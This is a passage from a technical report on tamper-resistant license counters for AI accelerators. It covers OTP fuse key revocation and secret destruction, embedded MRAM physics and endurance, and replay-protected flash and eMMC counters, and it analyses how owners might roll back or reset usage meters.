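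The number of hash-based keys is larger, probably because a key of the size Caliptra uses can sign only 2¹⁵, or 32,768, messages. That is still far more than a manufacturer is likely to need for firmware. In practice there may be fewer than 32 keys. Ordinary error correction fails for revocation bits for the same reason it fails for counters, so CHIPS Alliance recommends storing two copies of each bit. The reference design has only 32 cells for these bits, which leaves 16 keys and 15 changes unless the hardware provides the extra copies.

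A newer reference design has room for 16 lists of keys, each with its own revocation bits. If each list has four elliptic-curve keys, there are 64 in total. The provisioning guide has the hashes of all the lists programmed during manufacturing, so the manufacturer would have to generate some keys years before using them and keep the private keys safe. Spare keys are of little use if they leak along with the key they are meant to replace. For hash-based keys, CHIPS Alliance recommends using several secured machines in different places.

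Revocation has the same weakness as anti-rollback, since an owner who wants to run firmware signed with a leaked key benefits if the revocation bit stays at 0. Before issuing a license, a regulator could check Caliptra's signed reports, which cover the firmware's key, but this would not stop forged firmware that needs no license. An attacker could also leave the chip unable to start by revoking every key. CHIPS Alliance requires chipmakers to control who can write fuses in the field.

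An identity secret is harder to replace. CHIPS Alliance describes the manufacturer identity as not renewable, which is one reason for the field entropy. The owner can add it in four slots of 64 bits, and each addition produces a new owner identity key. But if an attacker has the seed and the owner has filled only one slot, there are just 2⁶⁴ possibilities to try. CHIPS Alliance assumes elsewhere in the same specification that any algorithm with less than 128 bits of security offers none. To meet that standard, an owner would have to fill two slots at a time, which allows two changes instead of four. (One passage still describes the field as two slots of 128 bits.)

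Some keys can change without using any new secret bits. Caliptra's boot code gives firmware access to a chain of keys, one for each security version. A one-way function turns the key for version 6 into the key for version 5, and so on. Version 6 can therefore read data that version 5 encrypted, but version 5 cannot get the key for version 6. If version 5 has a serious flaw, updating to version 6 provides a key that the flawed version never had. The whole chain comes from a seed, so this does not help if the seed leaks.

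### Destroying a secret

A chip can destroy a secret in OTP memory by changing its remaining 0s to 1s, which is about 256 bits in a random 512-bit seed. The CHIPS Alliance ROM specification includes a command for this. The boot code first writes a marker so that a power failure partway through does not cause integrity errors. It then overwrites the seed and its checksum and confirms that everything reads as 1s.

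Every chip treated this way ends up with the same seed, so a chip must not keep using that seed as its identity. For chips that need certification under the US government's cryptography standard, FIPS 140-3, CHIPS Alliance requires a permanent signal that the secret is gone. The signal puts Caliptra into its debug state, where it does not use real secrets. A chip can enter the scrap stage from any other stage without a password, so anyone who can reach the life-cycle controls can retire it permanently.

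OCP L.O.C.K. (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) specifies encrypted storage drives that cloud companies could erase with enough confidence to reuse them. Cloud companies now generally shred old drives because they do not trust the built-in erase functions. A L.O.C.K. drive encrypts its data with keys that depend partly on a 256-bit seed stored in fuses. Destroying the seed is a routine operation that makes all the data unreadable.

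The manufacturer provides between 4 and 16 slots for these seeds. Each slot starts blank, then holds a random seed, and ends as all 1s. A drive with four slots can therefore erase itself this way four times, and it needs a new seed after each of the first three. Once every slot is used, the drive can switch permanently to a mode that uses a fixed value of all 0s instead of a seed. The drive still works, but it can no longer erase its data by destroying a seed.

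To make the slots last, the drive also uses a second secret, stored in ordinary flash, which it can replace much more often. Destroying either secret makes the data unreadable, but an attacker with good equipment is more likely to recover an old value from flash than from fuses that have all been set to 1. The threat model is an attacker with the resources of a government, who may have stolen the drive and obtained any secret it shares with other drives or an outside party.

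Each new seed uses 256 bits, while each counter step uses one. eMemory's 3-nanometer block could still hold 640 seeds, enough for a new one every week for 12 years, so the limit of 16 is the designers' choice rather than a limit of the memory.

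## Embedded MRAM and other rewritable memory on the logic die

A usage meter that saves its total once a minute needs 22 rewritable bits, but in five years it would fill 2.6 million bits of OTP memory. MRAM provides rewritable bits on the logic die, storing each one as the direction of magnetization in a small layered element. It works on FinFET processes for which nobody sells flash. A chip can rewrite each cell about a million times, which is enough for the meter if it spreads its writes across a few locations. As of late 2026, however, the most advanced process with a commercial MRAM design is 8 nanometers, while leading-edge accelerators use 5 nanometers and below.

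### The magnetic tunnel junction

MRAM stores each bit in a magnetic tunnel junction, which has two magnetic layers separated by an insulating barrier about 1 nanometer thick. The reference layer's magnetization stays fixed, while the free layer's can point in either of two opposite directions. Electrons tunnel through the barrier more easily when the two magnetizations are parallel. In current junctions, the resistance is about three times as high when they are antiparallel, according to *Impact of external magnetic fields on STT-MRAM* (Dieny, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024). To read the bit, a circuit passes a small current through the junction and compares the resistance with a reference between the high and low values.

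A larger current writes the bit, and its direction determines the value. Each electron's spin makes it a tiny magnet. When electrons flow from the reference layer to the free layer, they arrive with their spins aligned to the reference layer and turn the free layer parallel to it. When they flow the other way, electrons whose spins match the reference layer leave the free layer easily, while those with opposite spins build up there and turn it antiparallel. This effect is spin-transfer torque, and engineers call the memory STT-MRAM to distinguish it from older types that used magnetic fields from nearby wires to write bits.

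Dieny and colleagues put the write voltage across the junction at about 0.5 volts and the pulse at a few tens of nanoseconds. A flash cell needs 8 volts or more across its oxide. *A Survey on STT-MRAM Testing* (Wu, Taouil and colleagues, 2020) gives a minimum write current density of about 1 million amperes per square centimeter, which is 13 microamperes for a junction 40 nanometers across (an assumed size). Blowing an eFuse takes around a thousand times as much current.

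Switching is partly random, because the free layer takes a varying time to start turning and a short pulse sometimes ends too soon. According to SemiWiki's *32Mb Embedded STT-MRAM in ULL 22nm CMOS Achieves 10ns Read Speed*, TSMC's 22-nanometer memory handles this with a controller that reads the old data, writes only the bits that have to change, checks the result and retries if necessary. A license counter needs this check anyway, since the chip must confirm each step before it starts work.

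### Building junctions among the wires

A factory makes a chip's transistors first, in the silicon, and adds layers of metal wiring on top. A flash cell is a transistor, so it has to be compatible with the metal gates and fins made in the first stage. MRAM's tunnel junction is a stack of thin films that does not need silicon underneath. The factory can put it between two wiring layers and connect it to an ordinary transistor below, so a new transistor shape causes less trouble for MRAM than for flash.

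TSMC's 22-nanometer MRAM needs two to five extra masks, compared with 12 or more for flash, according to SemiWiki. IBM's 14-nanometer version needs three extra masks and places the junctions between the first and second metal layers (*A 14 nm Embedded STT-MRAM CMOS Technology*). As with flash, the whole wafer has to go through the extra steps.

MRAM uses materials that are unusual in a logic factory. Wu and colleagues describe a stack of more than ten films, including magnetic layers of cobalt, iron and boron and a barrier of magnesium oxide. The resistance depends exponentially on the thickness of the barrier, so it changes greatly between 0.86 and 1.07 nanometers. To separate the junctions, the factory cuts the stack into pillars with a beam of argon ions. The beam can throw metal back onto the side of a pillar, where it may short-circuit the barrier.

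The factory has to heat the stack to crystallize it, but too much heat lets atoms move between the layers and brings the two resistances closer together. The junctions also have to withstand the heat of making the wiring above them. IBM's stack tolerates processing at 400 °C. *Advancing Automotive Memory* (Nenni, 2026), which describes an 8-nanometer memory for cars, reports that the wiring steps add more heat on newer nodes. The memory's engineers adjusted the composition of the free layer, after which heating improved the barrier's crystal structure and increased the difference in resistance.

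### How long a bit lasts

The free layer has to get over an energy barrier to turn from one direction to the other. Random thermal motion occasionally supplies that energy, and the bit flips by itself. The average time before this happens is

t = t₀ · exp(E/kT)

E is the height of the energy barrier, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, so kT measures the strength of thermal motion. The constant t₀ is about 1 nanosecond. Ten years is about 3.16 × 10¹⁷ nanoseconds, so an average life of ten years requires

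E/kT = ln(3.16 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 40

An average of ten years is not good enough, because 63 percent of the bits would flip at least once in that time. If only one bit in a million may fail in ten years, the average has to be 10 million years:

E/kT = ln(3.16 × 10²³) ≈ 54

Larger memories need a slightly higher thermal stability factor. *A Perspective on Electrical Generation of Spin Current for Magnetic Random Access* (2022) gives about 60 for a gigabit chip that should run for ten years without an error. This is close to the 61 that the formula gives for one expected failure among a billion bits. A license counter has so few bits that 54 would be ample. At that value, about one in 30,000 chips with a 32-cell counter would have a flipped bit after ten years, and error correction could repair it.

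The ratio also depends on temperature. If E stays constant, a cell with a ratio of 54 at 150 °C has a ratio of 77 at room temperature. This may be why Wu and colleagues give a much higher figure, more than 80, as the usual industrial requirement for ten years.

Designers can also make the barrier low on purpose. *Magnetic Tunnel Junctions for Timekeeping in Intermittent Computing Systems* (2026) proposes an array of junctions that flip by themselves while a device has no power. When the power returns, the device estimates how long it was off from the array's resistance. The formula gives an average life of about an hour for a ratio of 29. A licensed chip might use such an array to account for time spent off when enforcing an expiry date, but the owner could distort the estimate by heating or cooling the chip.

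### Retention against ease of writing

A bit that is harder to flip by accident is also harder to write. Combining Wu and colleagues' formulas for the energy barrier and the current density gives the critical current, the level a short write pulse must exceed:

I = (4αe / ηħ) · E

Here e is the charge of an electron, ħ is the reduced Planck constant, α describes how strongly the material damps the motion of its magnetization, and η is the efficiency with which the current turns the free layer. The current rises in proportion to E, while retention time rises exponentially with E. Raising the ratio from 40 to 54 takes about a third more current and makes the bit last a million times longer.

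That trade-off suits a counter that changes once a minute better than it suits working memory. *Evaluation of STT-MRAM as a Scratchpad for Training in ML Accelerators* (2023) reports that writing MRAM takes about ten times the energy and time of writing SRAM, the usual working memory on a processor. It also reports that the size of a cell depends on the transistor that supplies the write current, not on the junction. Moyer, in *Renesas, TSMC Embed Fast MRAM*, describes a choice between cells that approach SRAM's speed and cells that hold data for a long time.

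Better materials ease this trade-off. In the 8-nanometer memory that Nenni describes, engineers made the spin-transfer torque more efficient (a higher η), which reduced the write current without lowering the barrier. They also made that current less sensitive to temperature. Writing is hardest in the cold. SemiWiki reports that TSMC's 22-nanometer memory needs a write voltage that changes with temperature, because a voltage that works at 125 °C can fail at −40 °C.

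### Sharing a million writes

TSMC's 16-nanometer MRAM for cars holds 32 megabits and takes 6 nanoseconds to read. NXP (2023), which worked with TSMC on using the technology in car processors, reports that it lasts one million cycles and retains data for 20 years at 150 °C. The table compares it with three other memories, including Samsung's 8-nanometer one, which the company presented in early 2026.

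| Memory | Capacity | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 22 nm | 32 megabits | 10 ns read; 100,000 writes for code or 1 million for data; 10 years at 150 °C |
| TSMC, 16 nm | 32 megabits | 6 ns read; 1 million writes; 20 years at 150 °C |
| TSMC, 16 nm, for working memory | 16 megabits | 20 ns write; 10¹² writes |
| Samsung, 8 nm | 128 megabits | 8 ns read; works from −40 to 150 °C; write and retention errors below 1 per million |

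If each location can take a million writes, a meter that saves its total once a minute needs at least three locations to last five years, because it makes 2.63 million writes in that time. If the chip writes to them in turn, each gets about 877,000 writes. Saving once a second would take 158 locations of 28 bits each, or about 4,400 bits before error correction, which is a tiny part of a 32-megabit memory.

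A million writes is probably a cautious figure for endurance. SemiWiki reports that fewer than one bit in a million failed in TSMC's 22-nanometer memory after a million writes at −40 °C, so the test may have stopped well before the cells wore out. Dieny and colleagues put endurance at about 10¹² writes when the voltage across the junction is 0.5 volts. Faster writing needs a higher voltage, closer to the level that breaks down the barrier.

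*A 16nm 16Mb Embedded STT-MRAM with a 20ns Write Time* (Lin, Noguchi and colleagues, 2024) also reports an endurance of 10¹² writes, for the version TSMC designed as working memory. With that endurance, a meter could save its total to a single location every millisecond for more than 30 years. An owner who cut the power would gain almost nothing, even if the chip did not count use in advance.

### Making the count go only up

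Unlike OTP memory, MRAM lets a circuit lower a count as easily as raise it, so the logic around the memory has to forbid decreases. A designer could place a small controller between the memory and the rest of the chip and let it accept only two commands, one to read the count and one to raise it. To raise the count, the controller would go through these steps:

1. It reads every location that shares the counter and finds the highest valid count.
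2. It rejects the new count unless it is higher.
3. It writes the new count, with check bits, over the oldest location.
4. It reads the location back and reports success only if the contents are correct.

Firmware then cannot write to the memory directly, so even a compromised version cannot lower the count. A power cut during the third step damages only the oldest location and leaves the latest count intact. Ordinary error correction works here, unlike in a write-once counter, because the check bits can change in both directions. The controller in TSMC's 22-nanometer memory can correct two errors in a word.

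Suppose three locations hold 98, 99 and 100, and an attacker corrupts the one that holds 100. The highest valid count is now 99, so the owner has gained a minute. The chip can prevent this by adding one to the count at start-up for each location that fails its check, which brings the count back to 100. If an accidental power cut during a write triggers the same rule, the owner loses at most a minute.

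The controller protects the count only if nothing else on the chip can write to the memory. TSMC's 22-nanometer design includes a self-test circuit that the factory reaches through JTAG, a standard test port. Such circuits usually write patterns into the memory and read them back, which would erase a stored count. The manufacturer would have to disable this route and any debug mode that bypasses the controller before selling the chip.

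This is a weaker guarantee than OTP memory gives. A mistake in the controller's design could let an owner reset the meter, while a similar mistake in the logic around a fuse counter could at worst let the owner avoid the next write.

### Magnets and soldering

Dieny and colleagues say that current MRAM products can write correctly in magnetic fields of up to a few tens to about 100 millitesla, depending on the type, and can keep stored data in fields of up to a few hundred millitesla. The Earth's field is about 0.05 millitesla, and fields above 1 millitesla are uncommon in everyday life, so accidental disruption is rare. Manufacturers have shipped more than 150 million MRAM chips, and customers have reported very few failures from magnetic fields.

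The owner of a licensed chip might deliberately apply a magnet. Dieny and colleagues calculate that a strong 1 by 2 by 5 centimeter neodymium magnet produces more than 100 millitesla close to its surface but less than 30 millitesla 2 centimeters away. The strongest magnets reach 700 millitesla on contact. An owner would probably have to remove the accelerator's cooler to get a magnet close enough.

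A moderate magnetic field can stop the free layer from switching, so the write fails. The read-back used to detect writes that fail because of low supply voltage also detects this failure.

A stronger magnetic field can change stored bits. In Wu and colleagues' formula, a field H that opposes the bit multiplies the energy barrier by (1 − H/Hₖ)², where Hₖ is a property of the free layer. If H is half of Hₖ, a quarter of the barrier remains. The ratio of the barrier to thermal energy then drops from 77 to about 19, and the average life of the bit falls to about a quarter of a second.

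A magnet the size of a chip acts on all the cells at once, so the owner could not use it to write a chosen number. But it might set every cell to the same value, which would reset the meter if all 0s meant no use. The check bits should therefore make all 0s and all 1s invalid, and the chip should stop if no location holds a valid count. An owner could also try heating the chip until bits flipped at random, but the same check would catch nearly all of the resulting values.

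Chipmakers can shield MRAM from magnetic fields. TSMC put a 0.3-millimeter-thick shield on the package of its 22-nanometer MRAM and exposed it for 100 hours to a 350-millitesla field, which SemiWiki attributes to a wireless phone charger. The shield reduced the error rate about a millionfold, to roughly one bit per million. It protects well against accidental exposure, but an owner with time and tools could remove it.

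Soldering can heat a chip to about 260 °C during assembly, and any data the factory has already written must survive. SemiWiki reports that TSMC's 22-nanometer memory holds its data at that temperature for 90 seconds. By the retention formula, an error rate of one per million over 90 seconds requires a ratio of about 39 at 260 °C. If its barrier stayed constant, a cell that meets the ten-year requirement at 150 °C would have a ratio of 43 at 260 °C and should pass easily. However, magnetic layers weaken as they warm, which lowers the barrier. According to SemiWiki, TSMC's cells need a high barrier and a large write current because of soldering.

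A licensed accelerator could avoid this requirement if the factory wrote the keys into OTP memory and started the meter only after the chip was on its board. The designer could then choose cells that are easier to write, as long as they met the ten-year requirement at the chip's normal operating temperature.

### Permanent bits from the same junctions

Too high a voltage breaks down the barrier in a tunnel junction and leaves a permanent path with a lower resistance than either magnetic state. Designers can use this breakdown to make one-time-programmable (OTP) cells, which work like antifuses. A magnetic field cannot reverse the breakdown, so TSMC included these cells in its 16-nanometer, 32-megabit MRAM for data that must survive a strong field.

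Renesas has built both rewritable and one-time-programmable (OTP) cells into its 22-nanometer MRAM. *A 22-nm 32-Mb Embedded STT-MRAM Macro Achieving 5.9-ns Random Read Access* describes how to read both with the same amplifier by adjusting its operating conditions. A later Renesas test chip has 10.8 megabits of rewritable memory, according to Electronic Specifier's *Renesas develops embedded MRAM macro*. The chip also has 0.3 megabits of OTP cells that it can write in the field, nearly twice the capacity of the largest antifuse block that eMemory offers at 3 nanometers.

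A licensed chip could combine the two, for example by setting one OTP bit at the start of each day of use and counting the minutes within that day in rewritable cells. If the minute count failed its check, the chip would treat the day as used up and set the next OTP bit. An owner who scrambled the count with a magnet would lose up to a day of computing and gain nothing. The chip would need no more OTP bits than it would for daily licenses, and the rewritable count would never exceed 1,440. The controller would still have to prevent decreases, because an owner who could reset the minutes to a valid zero could repeat the same day forever.

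### What manufacturers offer in late 2026

Most commercial MRAM still uses older, 20-nanometer-class nodes, according to TechInsights' *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026), which describes TSMC and NXP's 16-nanometer chips for cars as a recent addition. NXP (2025) planned to send samples of its S32K5 microcontroller to its main customers from the third quarter of 2025. TSMC states in its 2025 annual report that the 16-nanometer MRAM qualified for use in cars that year, with fewer than one chip in a million failing after a million cycles.

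Samsung has developed an 8-nanometer MRAM process with yields high enough for mass production, according to *Samsung Electronics finalized the development of the world's first 8nm MRAM process* (Mertens, 2026). It writes 62.5 percent faster than Samsung's 14-nanometer version but fits only 11.5 percent more memory into the same area. In 2023 the company had expected a 30 percent increase in density. MRAM may be shrinking slowly for the same reason as eFuses, since both need a transistor large enough to carry the write current.

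In May 2026 the design company SemiFive and the Chinese chip developer ICY Tech announced that they had finished designing an AI chip that uses the 8-nanometer process and had sent it for manufacture. Digital Today reports that the chip is for devices such as PCs and robots and can run models with up to 2 billion parameters. It is much smaller than a data-center accelerator, but it shows that some AI chip designers want MRAM for reasons other than license counting. If makers of larger accelerators also included MRAM for their own reasons, a license counter could use a small part of it.

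| Node | TSMC | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or 14 nm | Qualified for cars in 2025 | Development complete |
| 12 nm | In development | None announced |
| 8 nm | None announced | Ready for mass production; first AI chip taped out in May 2026 |
| 5 nm | In development | Planned for 2027 |

Mertens's article gives two dates for when Samsung will produce MRAM at 5 nanometers, the end of 2027 in its headline and the end of 2026 in its text. The later date fits the plan that Samsung (2023) announced at an event in Munich, which was to add 14 nanometers by 2024, 8 by 2026 and 5 by 2027. It is also more plausible because in June 2026 Samsung had only recently secured the key technology for a 5-nanometer-class cell, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung reportedly moves closer to 5nm-class MRAM as TSMC advances its roadmap*.

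TSMC has given no comparable date, but it said in its 2024 annual report that it had begun developing MRAM at 12 and 5 nanometers to meet future demand from customers, including carmakers.

Accelerators already use newer nodes. LaPedus reports that TSMC has produced 3-nanometer chips since 2023 and planned to start 2-nanometer production in 2025. Nvidia's orders for AI chips are helping to keep Samsung's 4-nanometer lines full (Wang, *Samsung pitches 5nm as HBM4, Nvidia orders push 4nm lines to full*, 2026). Tesla's AI5 chip taped out on Samsung's 2-nanometer-class process in July 2026 (Shilov, *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*, 2026).

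If Samsung keeps to its plan, the newest accelerators will be about two generations ahead of its 5-nanometer MRAM when it arrives. The MRAM might still suit 4-nanometer chips, since 4-nanometer processes are often improved versions of 5-nanometer ones and the MRAM junctions sit in the wiring, away from the transistors. But the manufacturer would have to qualify the MRAM on the 4-nanometer process, and the current work is mainly for cars.

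### Resistive memory and charge-trap transistors

Resistive memory also sits among the wiring layers. A typical cell has a thin film of metal oxide between two electrodes. One voltage pulse forms a narrow conducting path through the film, and another breaks it, so the cell switches between low and high resistance. The bit does not depend on magnetization, so a magnet should not affect it.

TSMC sells resistive memory as a low-cost option for connected devices. Its version for the 12-nanometer N12e process qualified for commercial production in 2025, and LaPedus reported that year that versions at 7 and 6 nanometers were in research and development. Resistive memory is therefore a little ahead of MRAM at TSMC, but it still has not reached the nodes that accelerators use.

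Resistive memory also wears out sooner than MRAM. NXP describes MRAM's million write cycles as ten times the endurance of flash and other emerging memories, which suggests about 100,000 for resistive memory. A single location would still be enough for a meter that saves its count every hour, but saving every minute would take at least 27 locations.

Charge-trap transistors need no extra masks, because each cell is an ordinary logic transistor. Since the switch to metal gates, these transistors have had a high-k insulator that can trap electrons. Trapping is normally unwanted because it slows transistors as they age, but a circuit can cause it deliberately by applying a higher voltage than usual and letting the current heat the transistor. The trapped charge raises the threshold voltage, as in a flash cell, and a reverse voltage removes much of it. Engineers have demonstrated this memory at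 14 nanometers.

In principle the method could work on any process with high-k transistors, including leading-edge ones. But the insulator was designed for fast switching, not for storage. The change in threshold voltage is small, so designs usually compare two transistors to read one bit. Cells also tolerate far fewer rewrites than MRAM. Heat helps trapped electrons escape, so an owner could try to erase a count by baking the chip. A designer would have to measure retention and endurance again on every new process, and a demonstration at 14 nanometers is weak evidence that the method would work on a 3-nanometer accelerator.

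## Keeping the state in a separate chip

No current accelerator process offers rewritable non-volatile memory on the die, but it is cheap and common in separate chips made on older processes. An accelerator could keep its license number and usage meter in one of these chips. But the owner could reach the wires between the two chips and copy, change or replace the memory chip's contents. A separate chip protects a count only if nobody can lower the count and the accelerator can check that each reply is genuine and recent.

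### Restoring yesterday's contents

As with the license number earlier, encrypting and signing a usage record does not make it safe in an ordinary flash chip. The owner can still erase a day of use:

1. On Monday evening the record stands at 36 hours. The owner turns off the power and copies the flash. The owner cannot read the copy, but it is exact.
2. The accelerator runs all Tuesday, and the record rises to 60 hours.
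3. The owner turns off the power and writes Monday's copy back. At the next start, the accelerator decrypts the record, finds its own valid signature and carries on from 36 hours.

When the power comes back, the accelerator has only the permanent contents of its die and whatever it reads from the flash. Both are the same as on Monday evening, so any check will give the same result as it would have then, however strong the encryption. To detect the old copy, the accelerator needs something that changed on Tuesday and that the owner cannot set back, either on its own die or in the external memory chip.

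Software companies have the same problem. *Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) describes a supplier of machine-learning software that may want to limit how many models a customer produces with it. The customer could exceed the limit by restoring old files.

In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) tested the attack on the Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) of nine computers. Most PCs have a TPM, which stores keys and limits wrong PIN guesses. It is often a program inside the processor that keeps its data, including the count of wrong guesses, encrypted in a flash chip on the main board. The researchers copied the flash, changed the TPM's data (for example by entering a wrong PIN) and then restored the copy. Two AMD desktops accepted the old contents, and the count went back down. The other seven computers detected the change. Four of these had flash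 chips with a protected counter, and the other three, all Intel machines, must have kept the expected value somewhere else.

### An authenticated counter, message by message

The protected counter in those flash chips is a replay-protected monotonic counter (RPMC). It is an addition to SPI flash, the small chip that holds a computer's start-up software and connects to the processor by a few wires. Intel published the design in 2013, and JEDEC, which sets standards for memory chips, adopted it in 2021. Intel's *Serial Flash Hardening Product External Architecture Specification* uses a stored license to access a cloud service as its example of valuable data.

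Both chips hold the same secret key. The sender uses it to compute a keyed hash of the message, a short value that nobody can produce without the key. The receiver computes the same hash and compares the two. Intel calls the hash a signature, but it differs from a regulator's signature on a license, which the chip can check without holding a secret.

The processor and the flash chip exchange these messages:

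1. **Key.** In the factory, the processor sends a 256-bit root key. The flash chip stores it permanently, sets the counter to 0 and never reveals the key.
2. **Session.** After each power-up, the processor sends 4 bytes of data and a keyed hash. Both chips combine the data with the root key to make a temporary key for the messages that follow.
3. **Increment request.** The processor sends the counter's current value, say 41, with a keyed hash. If both are correct, the flash chip raises the counter to 42.
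4. **Read request.** The processor sends a 12-byte nonce, again with a keyed hash.
5. **Signed reply.** The flash chip returns the nonce, the value 42 and a keyed hash that covers both.

The increment request works only once because it contains the current value. If the owner records the request for 41 and sends it again later, the counter no longer matches. The nonce also protects the reply against reuse, since an old reply that gives the value 41 contains an old nonce.

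The flash chip answers an increment request with a status code, but the code has no keyed hash, so the owner could forge it. A licensed accelerator should therefore follow each increment with a read request and start work only when a signed reply gives the new value. The owner can block any of these messages, but then the accelerator stays idle.

No message lowers the counter directly, but the counters that Werling and colleagues tested return to 0 when raised past their maximum. Someone who knows the key could reset them this way, though it would take weeks. An attacker with the key could also replace the flash chip with a device that signs false replies. The key therefore has to stay secret in both chips, and an attacker can choose whichever is easier to read. As with other shared secrets, each accelerator should have its own key.

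One flash chip can serve several purposes. Winbond, a Taiwanese memory maker, lists four separate 32-bit counters in its datasheet *3V 256M-BIT SERIAL FLASH MEMORY WITH DUAL/QUAD SPI & RPMC* (2018). Each counter has its own root key, so a chipmaker, a computer maker and a software supplier can manage theirs independently, according to Winbond's *Add Multi-layer Authentication to Existing Designs with W25R*. On an accelerator, one counter could hold the license number and another the minimum firmware version. The chip fits the same connections as standard flash, so the board needs no redesign, but the accelerator must be able to send the extra commands.

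Werling and colleagues found that someone with physical access can defeat the counters in some existing products, so following the specification does not guarantee security.

### A protected block of memory

Phones and other small devices often store their data in eMMC, a package that combines flash with a controller. Part of this flash is a replay-protected memory block (RPMB), which stores data and a count. KIOXIA's *Introducing Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB) within the e-MMC and UFS Specifications* (2022) covers the same feature in UFS, another type of phone storage. SD cards and some solid-state drives can also have an RPMB.

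NXP's *i.MX RT eMMC RPMB Enablement* (2023) lists the contents of each 512-byte message: 256 bytes of data, a 32-byte keyed hash, a 16-byte nonce and a 4-byte write counter. The rest is mostly padding, with a few bytes for fields such as the address.

To write, the processor sends the data with the current value of the write counter and a keyed hash over both. The eMMC controller checks the counter and the hash, stores the data and raises the counter by one. If the owner resends an old write request, the controller rejects it because its counter value is out of date. To read, the processor sends a nonce, and the controller returns the data with the same nonce and a keyed hash.

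A write can span more than one message. In NXP's example, the processor writes two blocks of 256 bytes, and a single hash in the second message covers both, so an attacker cannot combine the first half of one write with the second half of another.

RPMB's write counter records only the number of writes, and it stops when it reaches its maximum, according to Prado's *RPMB, a secret place inside the eMMC*. The stored data can take any value, so someone with the key could replace a total of 60 hours with 36. With RPMC, the flash chip accepts only increments of one, but with RPMB the accelerator itself has to prevent a decrease. The key should therefore be in a small circuit that writes only higher totals, and replaceable firmware should not have access to the key.

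The messages can safely pass through untrusted software. OP-TEE, an open-source program that runs security functions separately from a device's main operating system, has no eMMC driver of its own, so the main operating system relays its messages, according to OP-TEE's *Secure storage*. The main operating system can lose or block a message but cannot forge one. An accelerator could in principle use a protected block in one of its server's drives the same way, but the accelerator would then work only with that drive.

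### Keeping a larger record fresh

A license record may contain more than one number, such as a list of features or a log of past use. The record can stay in ordinary flash if each version is tied to the current value of a protected counter, so that an old copy no longer matches the counter. Trusted Firmware, an open-source project for Arm processors, protects its table of stored objects this way.

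If the power fails after the accelerator saves a record but before it raises the counter, the two no longer match. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024), which uses a counter to protect the files of cloud programs, reports that a program in this state cannot restart without a fresh set of files. A badly timed power cut could likewise lock an honest owner out of a licensed accelerator.

Keeping the previous record as a backup prevents the lockout but can let the owner erase recorded use. Suppose the accelerator writes record 42, which adds a new license, and loses power before it raises the counter from 41. It goes back to record 41 and later writes a different record 42, which adds an hour of use. Once the counter reaches 42, both records are valid, so the owner can restore the first one, which doesn't include the hour.

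A protected memory block avoids both problems because it can hold a hash of the record instead of a number. The accelerator writes the new record beside the old one and then replaces the hash. The eMMC standard guarantees that writing a single block either succeeds completely or changes nothing, so after a power failure the hash matches either the old record or the new one. When OP-TEE has a protected block, it uses it to store one hash that represents the state of its whole encrypted file store. Without the block, it has no protection against someone restoring an old copy of the store.

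An accelerator that has only a counter can use a method that Gregor and colleagues developed for a database of keys and other secrets:

1. At start-up, the accelerator checks that the number in the record equals the counter.
2. It raises the counter by one before doing any work, so that nobody can load the same record again.
3. It keeps its running totals in working memory.
4. At shutdown, it stops work and saves a new record with the counter's current value.

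This takes only one increment per session, however often the totals change. After a crash, no record matches the counter. Gregor and colleagues treat a crash as a possible attack, and rely on well-maintained computers with backup power to make crashes rare. An accelerator could instead cancel the rest of its allowance and wait for a new license. Petrie's minimal design does this at every power-off, but here the owner would lose nothing in a normal shutdown. The last license number would need a second counter, because the accelerator must keep track of which licenses it has already accepted even when a crash makes the record unusable.

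A simple usage meter needs no separate record. A 32-bit counter has about 4.3 billion steps, so it can count minutes directly. Each license can set a ceiling for the counter, as in the write-once design. The accelerator would increment the counter at the start of each minute and wait for the signed reply before continuing.

### Speed and wear

The counters in older security chips are slow and wear out. Gregor and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that TPM counters can be incremented about 10 times a second and last for 300,000 to 1.4 million writes. At full speed, a counter would wear out in 8 to 39 hours. A counter incremented once a minute would last seven months to 2.7 years, which is too short for an accelerator, but one incremented once an hour would last at least 34 years. If the counter were incremented only at each start, 300,000 writes would allow 164 starts a day for five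 years.

Hartono and colleagues compare several types of counter. The last column of the table adds how long each would last at one step a minute. SGX is Intel's system for running protected programs on an ordinary processor.

| Counter | Maximum steps | Time to raise | Time to read | Life at one step a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | 1.05 million | 80–250 ms | 60–140 ms | 2 years |
| TPM | 300,000–1.4 million | About 25 ms | About 15 ms | 7 months to 2.7 years |
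| eMMC protected block | 4.3 billion | 20 ms | 3.8 ms | Over 8,000 years |

Their comparison also includes a counter that four servers maintain together, which has no usage limit. A write time of 25 milliseconds would allow 40 TPM increments a second, four times the rate that Gregor and colleagues give. Both papers took their figures from earlier work, and TPMs vary by model. Either rate is fast enough for a license counter, so wear is a bigger concern than speed.

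Newer measurements exist for flash counters, though apparently not for wear in TPMs. Werling and colleagues ran counters in flash chips from three manufacturers through all 4.3 billion values. This took about four weeks on a Winbond chip and six weeks on chips from Macronix and GigaDevice, or roughly 1,800 and 1,200 increments a second. These counters are more than a hundred times as fast as the TPM counters that Gregor and colleagues describe and allow thousands of times as many steps. A counter incremented once a minute would use less than 0.1 percent of the range in five years.

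Winbond rates its flash for more than 100,000 cycles of erasing and rewriting, far fewer than the 4.3 billion steps of a 32-bit counter. Intel points out that such a counter may therefore need more than 32 bits of storage. For example, a chip could count in unary, using one new bit per step, and erase the block only when it is full. With about 43,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, it could count 4.3 billion steps in 100,000 erasures.

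### What Nvidia's accelerators have now

The separate security chip on Nvidia's H100 board protects against firmware rollback, so it must have access to at least one stored value that the owner cannot set back. Nvidia's public documents do not specify how the chip stores this value, whether it has room for license records, or whether the GPU could request a count from the chip and verify the reply.

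The GPU itself contains a second security processor. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, it is the root of trust in Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, and in the later Blackwell generation. When the power comes on, it starts from fixed code in the GPU without waiting for the server's main processor. The driver then sends it the location of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which checks and loads the GPU's main control software.

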